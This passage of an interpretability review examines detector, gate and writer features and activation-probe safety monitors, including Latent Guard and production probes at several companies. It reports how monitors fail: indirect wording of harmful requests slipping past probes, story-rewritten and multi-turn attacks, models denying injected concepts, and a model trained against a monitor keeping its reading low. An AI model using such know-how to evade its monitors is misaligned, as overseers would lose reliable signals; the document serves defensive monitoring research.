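A group of 32 attention heads in the middle layers, which the researchers call gate heads, influenced whether the model named a position. Copying their outputs from an injected run into a clean one made the model name positions more often, and copying from the clean run into the injected one suppressed its reports. Unlike Gemma's gate features, which keep the model answering "No", these heads carry a signal that allows a report.

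One or two heads in a later layer, the router heads, mostly determined which position the model named. In one experiment, the researchers combined the gate heads' outputs from an injection at one token with the router heads' outputs from an injection at another. The models named the router heads' token in 38–40% of trials and the gate heads' token in only 3–5%. Resetting the gate heads to their clean values made the models answer "none" much more often than normal, even when the router heads supplied a location.

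This seems to conflict with the Gemma-3-27B results, where no single attention head mattered much, but a difference between the tasks could explain it. A disturbance at one token can affect the answer at the end of the prompt only if attention carries it there. In Lindsey's set-up, however, the injection continues through the question and the answer, so the MLPs at the final token can respond to it directly.

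### Whether the best detector is the best direction to steer

Injected concepts are an unusual kind of problem. Other evidence that detecting and responding are separate comes from studies of single behaviours, using various methods. Examples are the separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, and the 83° angle that Galeone and colleagues measured between detecting and refusing. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) ran the same tests on three behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B: deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim) and awareness that a situation is high-stakes, which is the closest of the three to an alarm feature.

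They compared the mean difference with logistic regression, which learns the weights that best separate the two groups of examples. Earlier studies suggested that logistic regression detects better and the mean difference steers better. To measure steering, Bajwa and Poesio showed the model a transcript without the behaviour, steered only that transcript, and asked the model whether the behaviour was present. They calculated

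effect = (D_steered − D_without) / (D_with − D_without)

where D is the probability of "YES" minus the probability of "NO". An effect of 0 means that steering did nothing, and 1 means that it changed the model's judgement as much as a real example would.

| Behaviour | Best detector on new kinds of data (AUC) | Best steering direction | Best detecting layer | Best steering layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
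| Deception | Logistic regression (0.722) | Mean difference | 12 | 11–15 |
| High stakes | Logistic regression (0.774) | Mean difference | 20 | 6–10 |
| Sycophancy | Mean difference at the last token (0.879) | Logistic regression with learned weights for each token | 19 | 6–10 |

The expected pattern held for deception and high stakes but reversed for sycophancy. The reversal may come from the data, because the sycophantic and honest replies differed mainly in their last word, and averaging over the whole reply diluted that difference. The best detector of sycophancy used only the last token, and Bajwa and Poesio never steered with it. In all three cases, the best detector differed from the best steering direction, but neither method was always the better detector.

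Changing the model's judgement also did not reliably change what it wrote. On real conversations, the strongest high-stakes steering had an effect of 1.34 on the model's judgement, more than a real high-stakes example would have. But the high-stakes score of the model's own replies rose only from 1.67 to 2.38 on a ten-point scale. On conversations like those used to find the direction, the score rose from 4.08 to 7.54, so the gap between judgement and writing depends on the data. A single language model scored the replies, 24 per setting, and nobody compared its ratings with human ones.

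Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, explain why a good detector can be a poor steering direction. A probe does best when it ignores parts of the activations that vary a lot for unrelated reasons. Suppose two groups of activations differ by 2 in their first entry, which typically varies by 4 within each group, and by 1 in their second, which varies by only 0.5. If the entries vary independently, the best linear probe divides each difference by the square of the variation:

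mean difference = (2, 1)

best probe = (2/4², 1/0.5²) = (0.125, 4)

The probe relies almost entirely on the second entry because the first is noisy. But if later layers respond mainly to the first entry, pushing along the probe's direction will hardly affect them. A push of length 1 along that direction moves the first entry by about 0.03, while the same push along the mean difference moves it by 0.89.

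Sadeghi and Becker tested a range of directions between these two extremes in three models. They scaled each push so that all of them disturbed unrelated text equally. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the mean difference than the best direction for probing was. For truthfulness, the best probe had only 21–64% of the mean difference's steering effect, but for sentiment it steered about as well.

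A probe's direction can also be the better one to steer with. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), which studies conflicting instructions, reports that the mean difference separated the cases best but steered the model poorly, while an average of four logistic regression probes steered it well. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), steering with a direction from a correctness probe had an effect of 9.1 percentage points, compared with −0.8 for a random direction.

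### Detecting the past and predicting the future

A feature that detects a refusal in finished text may do little to predict an upcoming one. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) measured this difference in four reasoning models and six behaviours, including refusing harmful requests and following instructions hidden in data.

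Researchers cut each answer off after every sentence and had the model finish it ten times from each point to estimate how likely each behaviour was. Small changes in wording could shift these likelihoods a lot. In one example, the model complied with a harmful request 70% of the time after one opening phrase and 40% of the time after another with nearly the same meaning.

The researchers then trained probes to predict these probabilities from the activations at the end of each sentence. In 64–91% of cases, depending on the model and behaviour, the probes correctly identified whether the behaviour was more likely than not to occur. Probes trained only on final answers, where the behaviour had already happened, did clearly worse early in the reasoning, but the gap closed as the model approached its answer.

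Kortukov and colleagues conclude that models represent past and future behaviour separately. Part of the gap could have a simpler explanation, since a probe trained only on final answers might fail on activations from the middle of a chain of reasoning even if the same features were involved.

To control behaviour, the researchers had the model write several versions of each sentence and used a prediction probe to choose one. In DeepSeek's distilled Llama model, this could lower the rate of complying with harmful requests from 70.2% to 29.0% or raise it to 89.5%. It usually did less damage to the text than steering with the mean difference from final answers. Because the method selects text without changing the activations, it shows that the prediction is useful, but not that pushing a prediction feature would change the model's decision.

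### What a model reports and what it does

Even when steering changes a model's description of itself, its actions may stay the same. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this in four open models in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*. They measured behaviour with two games in which a player can keep going for a larger reward or stop before losing it, and self-reports with two questionnaires. They applied the same steering directions in the games and the questionnaires.

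An effect counted only if it was more than 3.5 standard deviations from the average effect of random directions. Directions built from descriptions of a risk-taking person or personality passed this test in 31 of 40 comparisons on the questionnaires and in none of 40 on the games. Directions built from the model's own choices passed in all 16 comparisons on the games but had weak and inconsistent effects on the questionnaires. They kept only 7% of their effect when the researchers switched to the other game.

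Directions built from instructions to take or avoid risks seemed to move both. But most of their effect on the games came from cues about quantity, such as a tendency to choose larger numbers. After the researchers removed these and other surface cues, 32% of the effect remained.

The researchers combined a direction that changed behaviour with the reverse of one that changed self-reports. In 69–89% of these combinations, depending on the model, reported and actual risk-taking moved in opposite directions. The result shows that one intervention can change what a model reports about itself without changing the behaviour that the report describes. Risk-taking is a disposition, not an alarm, so the result applies to alarm features only by analogy.

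### Why a triggered feature may do nothing

The circuits suggest several reasons why raising an alarm feature might leave the output unchanged.

The feature may supply too little evidence to change the response. In Gemma-3-27B, detection depends on so many evidence features that no small group is enough to produce a report. The amount needed also depends on how strongly the model favours its current response. Sadeghi and Becker steered three models towards "unknown" on factual questions that they had answered wrongly. Steering raised the share of "I don't know" answers by 18 to 44 percentage points where the models had repeated the same wrong answer in at most two of five further attempts, but by only 2 to 5 points where they had repeated it at least four times. Researchers can test for this problem by raising related features together, or by raising one feature in cases where the model does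 not strongly favour one response.

A gate may also remain closed, in which case the evidence is strong enough to show up in later layers but another component maintains the default response. This happened when researchers reset the gates in Gemma-3-27B, and perhaps also when Claude 3.5 Haiku kept answering the question about Michael Jordan. Lowering the gate's activation while activating the alarm feature would test this explanation. If the response appears only with both changes, the detector was working and the gate was blocking the response.

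The push may also come at the wrong layer or token. For high stakes, the best layer for detection came at least ten layers after the best layers for steering, so by the time a feature is clearest, the layers that would have used it may already have run. In the experiments by Zou and colleagues, the router heads attended to the token just after the injected one, not to the injected token itself. Raising a feature at a token that later components do not read may have no effect, however strong the push. The direction of the disturbance also matters. Concepts that the models located well changed the relevant signals in the gate heads only 1.08 to 1.22 times as much as other concepts did, but those changes aligned 1.20 to 1.80 times as well with what the heads respond to.

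### Damping of small disturbances

Later layers can also reduce a disturbance before it reaches any gate. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) describes an experiment that gradually changes the activations after the first layer from those for one prompt to those for another. The output barely changes until the activations reach a boundary, where a small further step changes it substantially. Untrained models do not have these stable regions, and the boundaries become sharper with more training and in larger models.

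The damping is not equally strong in every direction. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026), researchers rotate the activations at an early layer towards a chosen direction, keeping their length constant, and measure the change near the end of the model. They compare pushes along single features, such as gender or wealth, with mixtures of two. If x and y are the two parts of a push, each measured relative to the push that would reach the boundary alone, the boundary roughly follows

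|x|^p + |y|^p = 1

With p = 2, only the total size of the push matters. p averaged 2.42 for directions from matched pairs of prompts and was close to 2 for random directions. At p = 2.42, an even mixture reaches the boundary at x = y ≈ 0.75 instead of 0.71, so it has to be about 6% larger than a push along either feature alone. The model is therefore slightly more sensitive to individual features than to mixtures of them, which would help it preserve meaningful signals while suppressing noise.

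*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026) describes the stable regions as basins that draw activations back towards states that produce coherent text. Steering changes the output by moving the activations from one basin to another. The researchers switched the language of a model's output more reliably when they adjusted the steering strength each time to cross the boundary between basins than when they used a fixed strength.

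If alarm features behave the same way, a weak push would mostly fade and a slightly stronger one could change the response abruptly. None of these three studies reports testing an alarm feature, so this remains a prediction. Researchers could check it by following the raised feature through the later layers. The disturbance should shrink before the model answers if it is being damped, but should still be there if a gate is closed.

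## What the results mean for monitors that read these features

A disturbance inside a model may never reach its answer, because later layers damp it or a gate keeps the default response in place. A monitor can still detect the disturbance by reading a detector feature, reading a writer feature or asking the model, but each method misses different cases.

| Monitor | What it misses | What sets it off falsely |
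|---|---|---|
| Reads a detector | Problems the model does not register, such as a harmful request in mild wording | Harmless inputs that resemble the problem, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process |
| Reads a writer | Problems the model is not about to respond to | A response that starts for some other reason, such as the refusal of a harmless request |
| Asks the model | Problems the model registers but denies | Leading questions, or anything that makes "yes" more likely |

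A monitor reading the error direction in the small DeepSeek reasoning model would have caught a mistake that the model never corrected and that a monitor looking for signs of "Wait" would have missed. Asking a model whether something has been injected can also fail, since large Qwen and Llama models often denied injections that had left a clear trace in their middle layers. A monitor could also read a gate feature, but it would have to treat a drop in the feature's activation as the alarm.

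### How far a push along one direction moves another reading

Suppose a researcher pushes the activations x by 10 along a writer direction w while a monitor reads a detector direction d. Both directions have length 1, and their cosine is 0.12, the value Galeone and colleagues found between a detecting and a refusing direction in Gemma-2-2B. The detector's new reading is

d · (x + 10w) = d · x + 10 × 0.12 = d · x + 1.2

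A push of 10 along the writer raises the writer's reading by the full 10. If both monitors raise an alarm at 5 above the usual reading, the writer monitor goes off and the detector monitor does not. The detector monitor is correct to stay off if the push has caused a refusal with no basis in the request. The same geometry can make a writer monitor miss a real problem, because a rise of 10 along the detector adds only 1.2 to the writer's reading.

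The calculation holds only at the layer where the push is applied. Later layers process the altered vector non-linearly, so a detector's reading there could change by much more than 1.2 or not at all.

### The arithmetic-error probe

A monitor for addition shows how much a good detector can achieve when the model has to correct its own mistakes. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) gave the chat version of Gemma-2-2B sums such as 327 + 471 and read the residual stream at the equals sign, just before the model wrote its answer. They trained some probes to predict the first digit the model was about to write and others to predict the first digit of the correct answer. In the last layers, the better probes of both kinds were right about 90% of the time, although the model got half of the sums wrong. A disagreement between the two predictions therefore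 suggests that a mistake is coming. Most of the error detectors they built, including one trained directly to predict mistakes, were right more than 90% of the time.

A probe might achieve this by learning to add. To test that, Sun and colleagues trained probes to read the digits of the two numbers at layer 5, and these probes were 88–100% accurate. Probes for the correct answer did well only in much later layers. If those probes were adding the numbers themselves, they should have worked as soon as the digits were available. The researchers think the probes refine partial information about the answer that the model has computed but fails to use.

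The detectors were also about 85% accurate on word problems, with no further training. The researchers then ran one detector on 685 steps from such problems. It flagged 178 real errors and 22 correct steps, so 89% of its alarms were right. The researchers describe the steps as roughly balanced between right and wrong, which suggests that the detector also missed a substantial number of errors.

After each alarm, the researchers told the model that the step looked wrong and had it redo the calculation. The two best wordings fixed 21 of the 178 flagged errors (11.8%) and left all 22 correct steps unchanged. A more forceful wording fixed 9.0% but made one correct step wrong, and the most detailed wording fixed 6.2%. At least 157 errors remained after a correct alarm and an explicit request to recheck. The weak point was the response to the alarm, and for addition a developer could send the flagged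 step to a calculator instead.

### A code-error alarm that flags almost everything

The feature that best predicted failing programs in Gemma-2-2B is a much weaker alarm than one would expect from its F1 score of 0.821. Tahimic and Cheng report that score and describe the feature's error detection as reliable. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged programs that are wrong (here 0.703), and recall, the share of wrong programs that the monitor flags (here 0.985).

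F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.703 × 0.985 / 1.688 ≈ 0.82

Whether 0.82 is good depends on how many of the programs were wrong. Tahimic and Cheng's percentages fit a test set of 388 programs, of which 272 (70%) were wrong. The table compares the feature with a rule that flags every program, using counts worked out from those percentages.

| Rule | Wrong programs flagged | Correct programs flagged | Precision | Recall | F1 |
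|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code-error feature | 268 of 272 | 113 of 116 | 0.703 | 0.985 | 0.821 |
| Flag everything | 272 of 272 | 116 of 116 | 0.701 | 1.000 | 0.824 |

Flagging every program scores slightly higher than using the feature. The feature's false positive rate is about 97%, so a developer who relied on it would have to review almost every program.

The feature carries some information about failure, but not much. Its AUC was about 0.6, which means a randomly chosen wrong program had a higher reading than a randomly chosen correct one about 60% of the time. Unlike F1, AUC doesn't depend on the threshold or the share of wrong programs.

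The same check undermines Tahimic and Cheng's conclusion that the model represents errors better than correctness. They drew it because a feature that predicts correct programs reached an F1 of only 0.504. But only 30% of the programs were correct, so labelling every program correct would score 0.46. The correctness feature therefore beats its baseline, unlike the error feature.

They also report that the error feature's F1 rose as high as 0.986 when the model chose its words more randomly. More randomness probably produces more wrong programs, which would raise F1 even if detection did not improve. If 97% of programs were wrong, flagging every program would give an F1 of about 0.985.

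### A classifier built on the harmfulness direction

Zhao and colleagues turned their finding about harmfulness and refusal into a monitor called Latent Guard. It reads the activations h at the last token of the user's instruction and compares them with two averages, one for harmful requests that the model refused and one for harmless requests that it answered:

score = cos(h, harmful average) − cos(h, harmless average)

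Latent Guard averages this score over the layers and flags the request if the average is zero or more. Zhao and colleagues compared it with Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model that Meta fine-tuned to classify unsafe text. On harmful requests that used persuasion to get past Qwen2's safety training, Latent Guard was right 75% of the time and Llama Guard 17.8%. Across the jailbreak methods they tested, they found Latent Guard comparable to or better than Llama Guard. The harmfulness signal stayed largely unchanged when they retrained a model to accept harmful requests.

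The 75% covers only harmful requests, and any monitor catches more of those if it flags more requests overall. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) controlled for this in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*. They tested 15 chat models on 2,248 reworded requests, including harmful ones made to look innocent and harmless ones made to look alarming. For each model, they set every monitor's threshold so that it flagged exactly as many harmless requests as the model itself refused, typically about 4.5%. The table gives the median share of harmful requests that each method then caught.

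| Method | Harmful requests caught |
|---|---|
| Latent Guard at the end of the instruction | 23% |
| Classifier based on word frequencies | 24% |
| Linear probe at the end of the instruction, with 2,000 training examples per class | 32% |
| The model's own refusals | 32% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 39.5% |
| Latent Guard just before the reply | 44% |

All of these monitors were close to perfect on requests similar to the training data, so an ordinary test would have hidden the differences between them. On reworded requests, Llama Guard beat the published version of Latent Guard in every model. The instruction-token activations had one clear advantage on persuasive wording, where a linear probe on them, trained with 2,000 examples per class, did better than a text classifier trained on the same examples.

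Moving Latent Guard from the end of the instruction to the last token before the reply nearly doubled its catch, but it also changed what the monitor reads. To show this, Mishra and colleagues took requests that one model refused and another answered, and measured how well each model's score predicted its own refusals. A score that reflects only the request ranks these cases the same way in both models. If it predicts the first model's refusals with an AUC of 0.7, it must predict the second model's with an AUC of 0.3, because their decisions are opposite. The statistic

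Π = (AUC for model A) + (AUC for model B) − 1

is then 0.7 + 0.3 − 1 = 0. It is positive when each model's score follows that model's own decision. For Latent Guard, Π was 0.04 at the end of the instruction and 0.23 just before the reply. For the model's own probability of opening with a refusal word, it was 0.45. The first position therefore gives mostly a detector reading and the second mostly a writer reading, as Zhao and colleagues had found in fewer models.

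A monitor that reads the writer features can catch harmful requests that the model doesn't refuse, because these features also respond when the model comes close to refusing. At the median values, the monitor just before the reply missed 6% of the harmful requests that the model refused and flagged 18% of those that counted as answered. But Mishra and colleagues had counted refusals by searching for stock phrases. When they checked 135 of the harmful requests that this method counted as answered, only 13 replies gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or sanitised answers, or refusals worded differently. Much of the monitor's advantage was therefore over the phrase search rather than over the model's actual refusals, and the monitor remains weakest on requests that the model is fully willing to answer.

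More training data did not solve this. As the researchers trained a linear probe at the same position on more examples labelled by harm, its score followed the model's decision less closely. Its advantage over the model's refusals fell from 8.2 percentage points with 100 examples per class to −2.5 points with 2,000.

The detectors also raised false alarms. When the researchers set the threshold using harmless requests with alarming words, the probe at the end of the instruction caught far more harmful requests than the model refused. But at that threshold it also flagged 59% of harmless requests in jailbreak-style wording, while the model refused only 4% of them.

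### Requests that the model would answer

A monitor adds little protection when it catches a request that the model would have refused anyway. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, therefore measured monitors separately on the requests that a model answers. Karne wrote each of 647 harmful requests in three versions with the same aim, from indirect to blunt. In eight attempts at each request, Google's Gemma-4-31B answered 12 of the blunt versions at least once, and 340 of the indirect ones.

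Karne set each monitor to flag 1% of harmless prompts. On the indirect versions, two activation probes and Latent Guard caught 66–71% of the requests that the model refused but only 21–24% of those it answered. Four guard models that read only the text also did worse on answered requests, although the best caught 55% of them.

Milder wording lowered the model's harmfulness reading, so the model answered the requests and Latent Guard didn't flag them. Karne measured this reading in standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts. It averaged 1.2 to 1.5 for requests the model answered and 3.1 to 4.9 for those it refused, and Latent Guard's threshold was 2.1. By contrast, some of the jailbreaks that Zhao and colleagues studied left the harmfulness signal strong.

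Karne then directly steered Qwen3Guard, a guard model that had flagged 26% of the indirect requests that Gemma answered. Adding the average difference between indirect and blunt requests to its activations raised this rate to 100% without changing the text. Adding a random vector of the same size left it at 26%. A direction computed from blunt and indirect versions of harmless requests raised it to 96%, so most of the effect came from bluntness and needed no information about harm. These flags were correct because the requests were harmful, but a guard that responds to bluntness will also tend to flag harmless blunt requests.

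Training reduced the problem but increased false alarms. After Karne fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on all three wordings of both harmful and harmless requests, it caught 89% of the answered indirect requests in a held-out set, up from 24%. But it also flagged 9.4% of harmless prompts that contained violent-sounding words, up from 0.4%.

### Asking the model

A monitor that questions the model needs no access to activations, but it depends on both the model's judgement and its willingness to report that judgement. Steering can change one without the other. When Zhao and colleagues strengthened the refusal direction, the model denied that a request for help making a bomb could cause harm.

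Bajwa and Poesio found a sharper conflict in Llama 3.1 8B. They steered towards sycophancy with a push equal to the average difference between honest and sycophantic replies. The sycophancy of the model's own replies rose from about 1 to more than 9 on a ten-point scale. Yet when the model judged an honest transcript with the same steering applied to it, it became less likely to call the transcript sycophantic. A monitor that relied on the model's judgement would have missed the change. The replies also became much less coherent, which may account for part of the increase.

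The high-stakes steering in the same study caused the opposite failure. It shifted the model's judgement of real conversations but barely changed its replies, so that judgement would have been a false alarm.

### Probes in production

Developers use activation probes mainly because they need little extra computation. The model has already computed the activations, so only the probe's own calculation is added. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of Gemma 3 27B, which it describes as having 46 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. A linear probe on every layer needs one multiplication and one addition per number, or 2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

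Anthropic's system for protecting Claude Sonnet 4.5 screens for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe scores every exchange as the model writes. If the score passes a threshold, a larger classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the exchange, and the system combines the two scores with weights of 0.55 and 0.45. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the full system flagged 0.05% for refusal. That figure includes any real attacks the system flagged, so the false refusal rate was no higher.

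The system used 3.5% of the computation of Anthropic's previous classifiers. Over roughly 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, paid attackers found one serious vulnerability, and none found a method that worked on all eight target questions. Frequent false alarms from the probe are acceptable because each one only triggers a second check.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind developed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their findings informed the probes Google now uses in Gemini. The table compares the error rates of their selected probe with those of Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to classify the same requests.

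| Type of prompt | Error | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts | False alarm | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions | False alarm | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Ordinary prompts with very long context | False alarm | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Short attack requests | Miss | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attack requests in very long context | Miss | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks that develop over several turns | Miss | 26.3% | 13.5% |
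| Known jailbreaks | Miss | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks that another model rewrote as stories | Miss | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much. Sending the most uncertain 8% of cases to Gemini Flash gave a lower overall error than either method alone, although the margins of error were wide.

A simpler linear probe, which averaged its score over the whole prompt, missed 99% of attacks in very long prompts because harmless text diluted the signal. For example, if 10 consecutive harmful tokens score 5 each and 990 harmless ones score −1 each, the average is (50 − 990) / 1,000 = −0.94, which looks safe. The selected probe instead computes a weighted average in every window of ten neighbouring tokens and keeps the highest, which here would be 5.

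In the newest account, *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) at Reflection AI trained a probe that carries information forward from one token to the next, so that each score reflects the conversation so far. They labelled requests, actions and explanations separately, because a harmful request may lead to a harmless refusal. With each monitor set to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for a language model reading the text. Running the probe on one extra graphics processor slowed text generation by only 0.6%.

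The researchers replayed earlier attacks on their model and counted an attack as blocked if the probe flagged it by the end of the response. This cut the success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%. The attackers had no chance to adapt to the probe, so a determined attacker might succeed more often. Kramár and colleagues found that their own techniques did little against attackers who adapt.

These results look much better than those of Mishra and colleagues or Karne, partly because the tasks differ. The probes from Anthropic and Reflection AI also read the model's reply, where harmful instructions may be obvious even if the request was mild. All three companies trained their probes on much larger or more varied data than Latent Guard's 200 examples. None of the three companies reports testing whether its probe reads a detector, a writer or a mixture.

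The studies also disagree about combining monitors, which helps only if the monitors have different weaknesses. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe and a text classifier made more independent errors than two text classifiers did, so combining them helped. In Karne's tests, 15 of 21 pairs of monitors missed the same requests more often than chance would predict. Those requests differed mainly in how blunt they were, and bluntness affected every monitor.

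### Whether a monitor needs a feature the model uses

A monitor's reading may be useful enough if it reliably accompanies the problem. The arithmetic probe supports this view. It compares the digit the model is about to write with the correct one, and the experiment doesn't show that the model makes this comparison itself. Text classifiers such as Llama Guard don't read the protected model's internal state at all. A signal that the model ignores even has an advantage, because it can be right when the model's behaviour is wrong, and a model that acted on every alarm would leave little for the monitor to catch.

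The argument for requiring monitored features to have a causal role is that they should be more reliable. A probe can learn any pattern that accompanies the problem in its training data, such as topic, length or bluntness, and it fails when that pattern changes. A feature that is necessary for a behaviour should be present whenever the behaviour occurs, so an attacker would find it hard to remove the signal without also preventing the behaviour.

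This argument is stronger for some features than for others. To write a working attack program, a model has to represent how the attack works, but not that the attack is harmful. A harmfulness feature may be part of what makes the model refuse, and the model can comply without it. Karne observed this in Gemma, since the requests it answered were those with a low harmfulness reading. A monitor that reads the same feature as the model's refusal mechanism will make the same mistakes.

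The results of Mishra and colleagues support the same conclusion. Of the 38 readings they tested, all that clearly beat the model's refusals also followed its decisions closely. The more independent readings gained at most about 3 percentage points over the refusals, except on the test with alarming but harmless requests. In these models, the readings most closely linked to behaviour detected more but were the least useful as a second opinion.

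A feature's causal role in the model's behavior is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a good monitor. It matters most when the monitor has to predict what the model will do next. Tests on reworded inputs and on requests that the model answers show better than a steering experiment whether the monitor can catch problems that the model would let through.

### Why steering a feature spoils its reading

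Once researchers set a feature themselves, its value is no longer independent evidence about the input. Suppose an error feature reads 1 on a correct program and 6 on a faulty one, and a monitor raises an alarm above 4. Steering with a strength of 5 raises the readings to 6 and 11, so the monitor flags both programs. Clamping the feature to 7 makes both readings 7, so no threshold can tell the programs apart.

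With steering, researchers could subtract the 5 they added and recover the original readings, but only at that layer and before the model writes anything. Simple subtraction can't undo how later layers respond to the steering. If steering changes the answer, it also affects every later token, even in layers below the steered one.

Switching a monitor to a different feature does not necessarily help. The push that Karne computed from only harmless requests still raised the harmfulness reading inside Qwen3Guard by 3.8 standard deviations. A monitor on the harmfulness direction would have responded as though the request had become more harmful.

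Similarly, if researchers suppress the direction that represents a model's suspicion that it is being tested, a low reading on that direction shows only that the intervention worked. They need other evidence, such as the model's behaviour, to find out whether it still treats the situation as a test. A model trained against a monitor may also learn to keep the reading low without changing the behaviour the monitor is meant to detect.

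In the selective steering that Tahimic and Cheng propose, steering would alter the activations that the error predictor reads, because the predictor is in layer 19 and the "correct" steering feature is in layer 16. The system would need to process the exercise without steering, take the predictor's reading at the last token of the prompt, and only then decide whether to steer. A second reading during steering could not show whether the intervention had fixed the program, but running the program's tests could.
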